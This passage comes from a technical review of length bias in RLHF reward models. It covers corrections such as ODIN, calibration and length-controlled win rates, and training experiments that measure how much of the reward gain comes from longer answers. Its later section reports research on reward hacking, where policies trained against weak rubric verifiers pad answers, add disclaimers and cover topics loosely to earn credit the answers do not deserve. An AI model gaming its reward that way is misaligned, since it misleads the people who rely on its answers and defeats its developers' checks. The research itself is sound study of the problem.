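ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the reward model's output into a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Both come from the same network through separate final layers, called heads. Besides fitting the preference data, training minimises

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

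where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The first term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, and the second pushes the length score to follow length closely. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone. Cai and colleagues object that zero linear correlation does not guarantee independence. A score that favours both very short and very long answers can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it heavily.

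Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, change the training data instead. They start with pairs in which the longer answer, A, beat the shorter one, B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length while trying to keep its meaning. If a reward model that scored A above B scores the rewrite below B, they infer that length decided the original choice. By this test, 47% of 49,861 pairs showed length bias. They add the reversed pairs to the training data, along with pairs that match an answer with a worse one of the same length. Some reversals may occur because the rewrite lost substance, though a classifier filtered out rewrites that had changed the meaning.

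Kim and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen a clearly shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs, the retrained model on 49.3%, and a version of ODIN built on the same base model on 46.3%. Random choice would give 50%, so the correction removed a strong bias towards the longer answers people had rejected, but the model still did no better than chance on these pairs. On the first version of RewardBench, all their reward models scored between 48.6% and 50.6%. These models had only 3 billion parameters, and results may differ for stronger ones.

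Cai and colleagues take another approach, which they call response-conditioned modelling. To the usual preference pairs they add comparisons of one answer under two prompts. Suppose an answer is 200 words long. It should score lower when the prompt asks for at most 100 words than when the prompt sets no limit:

$$P(x \succ x_{\text{limit}} \mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x_{\text{limit}},y))}}$$

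Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x_{\text{limit}}$ is the prompt with a length limit that the answer breaks, and $y$ is the answer. In a second set of comparisons, an answer scores higher under a prompt whose limit it meets than under the original prompt. Each comparison uses the same answer on both sides, so its length alone cannot explain the difference, and the model has to learn when length matters. Both sets are needed because the model trained on only the first lowered its score whenever a prompt mentioned a limit, even one that the answer met.

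In the test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair of answers twice, once with the better answer longer and once with it shorter, so always choosing by length scores 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 54% and 61%, ODIN between 56% and 68%, and the response-conditioned models between 70% and 73%. ODIN beat the ordinary model on five of six base models, and the response-conditioned models beat the ordinary model on all six, by 10 to 17 percentage points. The response-conditioned models also learned to judge whether answers followed length instructions, where ordinary reward models had done no better than chance.

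Developers can also correct the scores without retraining anything. Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length and subtract it:

$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat m(L)$$

They estimate $\hat m(L)$ with local regression, which fits a line to the scores of answers near length $L$ and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Suppose a 1,600-character answer scores 2.0 and a 600-character answer scores 1.5, while the average scores at those lengths are 1.6 and 0.9. The long answer has the higher raw score, but subtracting these averages leaves it with 0.4 and the short answer with 0.6.

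Across the 33 reward models, calibration cut the average correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023. RewardBench accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, and the worst case was a loss of about one point. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by 2.18 points and cut the correlation only to 0.209. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be negligible for one model and excessive for another. Calibration's main weakness is that it assumes true quality does not vary with length on average. Where longer answers are better, it also subtracts part of the reward for their quality. For such cases, Huang and colleagues offer a constant that removes only part of the estimated length bonus.

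Fein and colleagues reduce length bias by changing the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations over verbose correct answers and over concise correct ones, and take the difference as a "verbosity direction". They then remove the component along this direction from each new answer's activations before calculating its score. This significantly narrowed the accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers in both the older model and the newer ones, without lowering accuracy on concise answers. Unlike a per-token penalty, the method doesn't require developers to know in advance whether the reward model favours longer or shorter answers.

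### Length-controlled win rates and style control

Evaluators face the same problem when they rank finished models. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate, based on a logistic regression that predicts each verdict:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \text{logistic}\!\left[\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right]$$

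The logistic function turns any number $u$ into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The first two terms are the general strengths of model $m$ and baseline $b$. The third is the effect of the length difference, where $s$ is the typical spread of that difference and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. After fitting the regression, the evaluators set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

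For example, ignore the instruction term and suppose that the model's strength exceeds the baseline's by 0.2, its length coefficient is 0.8 and its answers are longer by exactly $s$. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, so the predicted win rate is logistic(0.81), or 69%. Without the length term it is logistic(0.2), or 55%, so longer answers account for 14 of the model's 19 percentage points above 50%.

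Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to people's votes. The leaderboard estimates each chatbot's strength with a Bradley-Terry model. Style control adds terms to that regression for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, then ranks chatbots by the strength estimates alone. All chatbots share one set of style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

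Huang and colleagues report that the AlpacaEval correction reduced the benchmark's gameability from 27.9% to 11.0%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's February rankings rose from 0.927 to 0.975, but with the larger August version it rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. Neither regression shows why longer answers win. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more, the length coefficient includes that merit and the correction removes it. AlpacaEval's regression also requires the identity of the model and the instruction for each answer, so it does not directly provide a corrected reward for training.

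### When people want the longer answer

These corrections mostly treat a link between length and preference as an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), itself a debiasing paper, questions whether the correlation should be zero, because people often value detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult subject may welcome a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot probably wants one sentence.

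Their reward model has separate quality and length heads, as ODIN does, but keeps both and adds a third part that reads the prompt and sets a weight $w(x)$ for length:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

They used WebGPT's human comparisons to test it against an ordinary reward model, ODIN, and a model trained on length-balanced data. They also split the test pairs by whether the raters had chosen the longer answer.

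| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy | Error rate where raters chose the longer answer | Error rate on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | −0.11 | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two blunt corrections removed the correlation with length but lowered overall accuracy by three to four points. Compared with the ordinary model, they made far fewer errors when raters had chosen the shorter answer, but more than twice as many when raters had chosen the longer one. The adaptive model also had almost no overall correlation with length, but it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model.

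Bu and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as evidence that blunt corrections discard a legitimate preference, but accuracy here means agreement with raters. If the raters had a length bias, a perfectly debiased reward model would also disagree with them more often, so the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A comparison of trained policies gives their interpretation some independent support, because at least the harshest correction seems to have removed something useful. GPT-4o, which was close to neutral in Soumik's padding test, judged each policy against one trained with the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with length-balanced data won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. The policy trained with ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and the one trained with the adaptive model won 37% and lost 28%.

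How much a length correction improves accuracy also depends on the test set. Huang and colleagues' calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench, while Bu and colleagues' blunt corrections lowered it on WebGPT. A correction helps more when the shorter answer is often the right one, so neither result shows how strong a correction should be for other prompts.

### What changes when a policy searches for high scores

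A static test measures a scorer on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The final scores therefore depend on how the scorer treats kinds of answers that may be rare or absent in the test, such as answers twice as long as any it includes.

Pooling answers from different prompts can also hide the length bias that affects training. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 0.80 and 0.90, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0.75 and 0.85. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, but within each prompt the longer answer scores 0.10 higher. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so it would reinforce the longer one both times. Fein and colleagues make the related point that corrections based on statistics pooled over prompts may not work when a developer picks the highest-scoring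 of several answers to one prompt.

Static tests of a reward model can be poor predictors of how long a policy trained on it will make its answers. Bu and colleagues' three corrected reward models all had near-zero correlations between reward and length, from −0.11 to −0.02. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the policies trained on them wrote answers that were 37% shorter with length-balanced data, 4% longer with ODIN and 15% longer with the adaptive model.

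Huang and colleagues used calibrated scores to choose preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. With the same reward model and calibration, Llama 3 8B's answers shrank from 1,967 to 1,867 characters, while Gemma 2 9B's grew from 1,521 to 1,798. Without calibration, both models' answers grew to about 2,400 characters.

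A reward model can do poorly on fixed test sets and still provide a useful training signal. Kim and colleagues' retrained reward model performed close to chance on the first version of RewardBench and on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. Yet the policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, against 19.0% for the policy trained with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter.

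Removing one bias from a reward model may also lead the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this can happen when the reward model relies on several flawed but correlated cues that each carry some information about quality. Length and formatting could be two such cues. After correction for length, a reward model could pass every padding test and still reward headings and bulleted lists, and a policy trained on it could learn to add those instead of extra sentences.

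## Training experiments with learned reward models

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues ran the best-known training experiments on length bias to try to measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning was due to longer answers.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" used PPO to train fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters in three settings, one per preference dataset: WebGPT, with 19,600 human comparisons; Stack, with 100,000 pairs ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with 40,000 synthetic pairs from conversations with an assistant. The average answer more than doubled in length on WebGPT, and grew from 203 tokens to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

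Some of the growth in length was useful. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but padded the answer by discussing the glass, the cups, and the salt and sand.

### Non-length reward gain

To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they compared the average reward before and after training, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

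$$\text{NRG} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in bucket $k$, counting both models, and $n$ is the total. Suppose that training raises the average reward for short answers from 0.20 to 0.25, and for long answers from 1.00 to 1.05. If the share of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average goes from 0.36 to 0.89, a gain of 0.53. The non-length gain is 0.05, or 9% of the total. The rest comes from the larger share of long answers.

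| Setting | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets of answers closer in length. The share rose to 15%, though the total gain in that run was only 0.20. The Stack figure probably understates the effect of length, because answers there were already near the 256-token limit before training and the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

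Non-length reward gain also measures reward rather than quality. Some of it may come from exploiting another weakness of the reward model, and some of the remaining gain may come from useful additions.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{L_{\text{target}}} - 1\right|$$

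An answer of the target length scores 1, and the score falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, answers of 78 and 234 tokens therefore both score 0.5. As a further comparison, they drew eight answers from the starting model, without training it, and kept the longest.

The table gives average length in tokens and the win rate against the starting model. The raters were language models.

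| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with a reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward matched the reward model in all three settings. A preference for longer answers among the simulated raters would explain the results only on Stack, where every method did about equally well. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers produced an average length of 141 tokens but no improvement, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons.

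Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive or broken text is an easy way to reach a target length, but it is improbable under the starting model and so incurs a large penalty. The policy therefore has to reach the length by writing fuller answers that are already plausible under the starting model. When the penalty was removed, answers on WebGPT and RLCD got longer and most of the improvement disappeared. The policy thus learned something besides padding from the length-only reward, even though the reward formula doesn't measure quality. A win rate of 58% is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned anything from a reward model about what people value.

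### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried four changes to PPO:

- They tripled the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They scaled the reward by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They omitted long outputs, replacing any answer above a threshold with another answer from the batch so that no update could reinforce it.
- They added a length penalty, $r' = r + (1 - L/M)\,\sigma$, where $M$ is roughly the starting model's average length and $\sigma$ is the recent standard deviation of rewards. An answer twice as long as $M$ loses one standard deviation.

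The next table gives length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO, so 50% is a tie. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
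| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |

On WebGPT, reward scaling removed 102 of the 130 tokens that ordinary PPO had added, with no significant loss in win rate, so most of the added length was inflation, at least as these raters judged it. On RLCD, the shorter policies lost significantly more often, so some of the added length, or something learned along with it, was useful.

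None of the changes brought answers back to their starting length, and every run that worked earned less reward than ordinary PPO. With the stronger KL penalty, RLCD answers were slightly longer than with ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues interpret the failed runs as a sign that PPO relied heavily on length, since the policy had little else to improve when it couldn't make answers longer. The penalties may instead have been too blunt, although several variants failed in similar ways.

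### The reward models behind the growth

These results suggested that the problem came from the reward models. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated reward with length within each set, which avoids the distortion from pooling different prompts. The average correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

The preference data favoured longer answers much less strongly than the reward models did. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. To see how this modest preference became a strong correlation, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair. For most pairs, it stayed close to zero. The model was confident mostly on pairs where length clearly favoured one answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the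 longer answer. The reward models seem to have learned to favour length from a minority of easy pairs and to have learned little from the others.

One remedy balanced the data by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. Another, random pairing, added examples that ranked a poor answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. The table shows each reward model's accuracy and then its correlation with length.

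| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced data | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT but left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, it lowered accuracy by seven points and hardly changed the correlation.

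The success was on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, down from the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, even though the reward model was eight points less accurate. Random pairing won 58% on Stack, but its answers were as long as before. On RLCD, random pairing lowered the correlation, but answers still grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO.

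The balanced Stack run also helps to separate the two causes of length growth. Changing only the reward model made answers shrink instead of grow, so averaging the loss over tokens cannot have been the main cause there. A run with a reward model for harmlessness supports this. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because a refusal is both short and harmless, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. The growth was not limited to PPO, since direct preference optimization lengthened answers in all three settings, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

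### What 7B models and simulated raters can show

The raters were 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier. They judged responses to 500 prompts per setting, which gives each win rate a standard error of about two percentage points, too large to distinguish 56% from 58%. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment also can't show that people would have found the two policies equally good.

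The reward models were also weak. On WebGPT, the ordinary one was only six points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer. Increasing the model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy only slightly, so the limit was probably the data rather than model size. The results show what happens when a policy optimises a reward model that has learned little besides length, but not how it would behave under a much better one.

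Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did use human raters in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model alongside a much smaller one that received deliberately noisy inputs. The small model was meant to absorb simple cues such as length, and they discarded it before training the policy. PPO made one policy's answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the corrected one. Human raters gave the shorter answers a 57% win rate, counting a tie as half a win. The simulated raters in AlpacaFarm, the system Singhal and colleagues used, also preferred the shorter answers, with a win rate of 61%.

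Shen and colleagues compared only a limited number of answers by hand. The growth in answer length also varied a lot between policies. PPO with an ordinary reward model lengthened the answers of two other policies by only 2% and 7%. In a separate test on summaries, removing the KL penalty made the output more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

### Newer reward models

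Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide the most useful recent comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time, with no KL penalty, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, open-ended chat requests, or an equal mix of mathematics and chat. The reward came from either a checker or Skywork-Reward-V2, a modern reward model.

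The table shows the median answer length on AlpacaEval and two win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by Qwen2-72B. The length range in the first row covers both runs that used a checker.

| Training prompts and reward | Length (tokens) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checker | 434–440 | 30.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 400 | 33.2% | 34.3% |
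| Many subjects, reward model | 528 | 53.4% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics and chat, reward model | 665 | 68.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 729 | 68.8% | 61.2% |

With the same reward model, answers became longer as the training prompts became more open-ended. Loss averaging is an unlikely explanation, because Yin and colleagues gave every token in a batch equal weight instead of dividing each answer's loss by its length. But on a set of 500 mathematics problems, every run stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466.

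Length explains little of the improvement, unlike in the 2023 runs. The base model's median answer on AlpacaEval was already 668 tokens long, and its length-controlled win rate was 4.3%. The policy trained on mathematics and chat wrote answers of almost the same median length but reached 54.0%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, style control lowered the win rates of the policies trained on chat prompts by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change the ranking.

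The choice of judge made more difference. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, the chat policy scored 15 points higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained on mathematics with a checker. The lead fell to about 8 points when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports even less growth with the same reward model. The experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from the same dataset as Yin and colleagues' chat requests. After 600 steps without a length penalty, answers had grown from 192 to 204 tokens on average over four runs. These runs started from an instruction-tuned model and used a KL penalty, and either difference could have limited the growth.

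Modern training can still inflate answer length severely. Li and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, traced a similar failure to their learned reward. The reward comes from a small classifier trained to distinguish example answers written by GPT-5.1 from the policy's own, using eight visible features that include length, topic, and ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they froze the classifier before training, it gave length a positive weight, and the policy's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the examples averaged only 532.

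That policy won 58.1% of comparisons with the original instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning on the examples alone had reached 79.0%, so reinforcement learning had made the policy worse. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured padded answers in Soumik's test, so a bias against long answers is unlikely to explain the fall. Removing length from the features, with the classifier still frozen, raised the win rate to 83.7%. Keeping length but refitting the classifier as the policy changed raised it to 85.8%, with answers of about 648 tokens.

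The lengths in this experiment may not hold for large reward models. A run that skipped the fine-tuning step did not show the same runaway growth in length.

A better reward signal can also shorten answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared a reward model trained on people's written critiques with one trained only on which answer they chose. After 100 steps of GRPO, the policy trained with the critique-based model wrote shorter answers and won 52% of comparisons with the other policy and lost 39%, averaged over four judges.

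Length can also grow in text that the reward model never sees. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says that length increased rapidly, mostly in the reasoning, when the reward model judged only the final answer. NVIDIA does not count this as reward hacking, because extra reasoning does not directly raise the reward. Training can still reinforce it if it slightly improves the answer, or if the optimiser itself favours length. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, also rewarded only the answer and saw reasoning grow. The reasoning seems to have been useful in their runs. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy that reasoned first averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks after training, compared with 35.8 for one that answered directly. They also found that policies that reason do not necessarily exploit length more.

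### How much of the gain is length

In the 2023 experiments, length accounted for about half to nearly all of the gain in reward. There is no equivalent figure for newer reward models, but Yin and colleagues' win rates allow a rough estimate. Their chat policy led the policy trained on mathematics with a checker by 38.0 points on AlpacaEval before length control and 31.3 points after it, so length accounts for about 18% of the original lead. The same calculation gives 35% for the policy trained on mathematics and chat, and about 7% for the chat policy on Arena-Hard, where the correction also covers formatting.

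Two of these shares are below the roughly one-third that OpenAI found with human raters in its 2020 summarisation work, and one is close to it. The shares are all rough estimates. They are probably too large where the correction also removes credit for useful information, and too small where the regression misses part of a judge's bias.

The share of progress attributed to length can also change during a run. Between the fifth and tenth of 15 passes through the training prompts, the chat policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 11.9 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by 2.7. Over the last five passes, the raw rate rose by 10.4 points and the length-controlled rate by 16.1. A developer who stopped after ten passes would have attributed much more of the progress to length than one who finished the run.

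Inflation can be large even when length accounts for only a small share of the gain, because many of the added tokens may still be unnecessary. Weng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without a length budget. The model trained without the budget wrote substantially longer answers, but the two models scored about the same after a correction for length.

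## Training experiments with judges, rubrics and added reward terms

Rubrics show more clearly than reward models which parts of a reward lengthen answers, because each criterion is judged separately. Answers more than doubled in length in some training experiments with rubrics and shrank by almost half in others.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training language models, ran the most detailed of the experiments in which answers grew. Their paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes four main runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. Each prompt came with its own rubric. During training, a language model acting as the verifier decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

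$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and limiting each answer to 2,000 tokens. In both medicine and science, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. On answers from the model before GRPO training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The panel's members were imperfect graders themselves, scoring about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure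 of agreement, against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts. Scores reported for human graders on similar benchmarks are in the same range.

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. To measure the difference, the researchers calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected, where "newly credited" means credited by the verifier since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. In the weak-verifier runs, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share also rose under the weak verifier for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

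The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited answers that met only part of a compound criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. All three mistakes reward a policy for touching on many topics loosely.

Answers grew in all four runs. In medicine, they reached 4.1 times their original length with the weak verifier and 2.8 times with the strong one. In science, they reached 2.4 times and 1.6 times. The strong verifier reduced the added length by about two-fifths in medicine and by more than half in science. The two runs in each subject differed only in the verifier, so loss averaging is unlikely to explain the gap, although the researchers ran each configuration only once. The token limit may also have kept the longest answers from growing further. If both medical runs started from the same answer length,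 answers in the weak-verifier run ended at about 8,600 characters, close to 2,000 tokens.

### Higher scores for answers that judges liked less

Verifier mistakes were less common in the medical run with the strong verifier, but its answers still grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the panel's judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. A general bias among judges towards longer answers cannot explain the second result, because these judges chose the shorter ones.

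The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The prompt for these judges listed conciseness as a dimension and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The score for factual correctness also depended on the number of wrong claims rather than their proportion, so one or two meant a 5 and three or four meant a 3. A longer answer would therefore score lower even if each of its claims was just as likely to be right. This matches what the researchers found when they extracted individual claims. Answers that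 met more of the criteria requiring content contained more wrong claims, but not a noticeably higher proportion of them.

The fall in the ratings still reflects a real problem, because a medical answer with four errors in forty claims exposes the reader to more false information than one with one error in ten. But the results are more consistent with a policy that makes more claims at about the same accuracy than with one that has become less accurate.

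The effect also depends on the question. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy's average answer grew from 2,067 characters before training to 3,444 after. Its overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. The policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the fact that they are more balanced than the training rubrics cannot explain the smaller growth.

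### Criteria that reward presence

The researchers attribute the remaining growth to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease, a specific fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding faults, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the total weight and absence-based ones for 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. Specific factual assertions alone made up almost half.

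A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or irrelevant. The imbalance therefore probably appears in many rubrics, including those that experts write. By the same classification, 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria are presence-based.

During the strong-verifier run, the share of presence-based weight that answers earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added about 13.4 points to the total score and the second subtracted about 0.2. Even if the trained policy had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, about a third of what it gained on presence-based criteria. The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The share earned there rose from 25.6%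 to 60.4%.

The researchers followed each prompt across eight checkpoints and compared its answers only with one another. Length correlated with the score on presence-based criteria (0.525) but not with the score on absence-based ones (−0.005). The researchers caution that these correlations do not establish a cause. Length and the presence-based score both rose during training, so either would also correlate with anything else that rose steadily. A direct test would be to train again with different weights or with added criteria that penalise specific faults, and the researchers name both as next steps.

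### Rewards that count matches

A reward without a rubric can have the same weakness. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and list the emotions of the person in it, with no restriction on which words it used. The main reward compared this list with emotion words chosen by human annotators. It used emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions, so that "joyful" could match "happy".

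The comparison ignored synonyms, so adding them did not lower the reward, and each word with a different meaning gave the model another chance to match an annotator's label. The model learned to produce long lists full of redundant words. Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor that fell below 1 when the model's list had more words than the annotators' list. They tried three versions of this factor. In the table, $n$ is the number of words in the model's list and $m$ is the number in the annotators' list.

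| Factor when $n > m$ | Value for 8 words against 4 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| $\log m / \log n$ | 0.67 | 68.05 |
| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $1/(n - m + 1)$ | 0.20 | 67.60 |

All three factors stopped the overlong lists, though the strictest one also degraded the reward. The unpenalised model has the highest benchmark score, but the benchmark uses the same kind of matching that gave long lists their advantage, so some of the 0.34 points lost with the mildest factor may have been undeserved credit for long lists. The logarithmic factor is not always the mildest, because when the annotators chose a single word, it is zero for any longer list.

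The incentive can also affect reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to answer questions about sound recordings, using a rubric to score the reasoning behind each answer. The rubric changes during training. At each step, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares eight attempts at the same question, proposes criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones, and grades all eight. The software then discards any criterion that all or none of the attempts meet.

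With a fixed rubric, growth has a natural end, because a policy that already meets every criterion gains nothing by writing more. An evolving rubric replaces the criteria that the policy has mastered, so further reasoning can keep earning credit. Yu and colleagues warn that this favours ever longer reasoning, which may become repetitive, circular or hallucinated. They therefore add a length term to the reward:

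$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{rubric}} + \delta\left(1 - \frac{L}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

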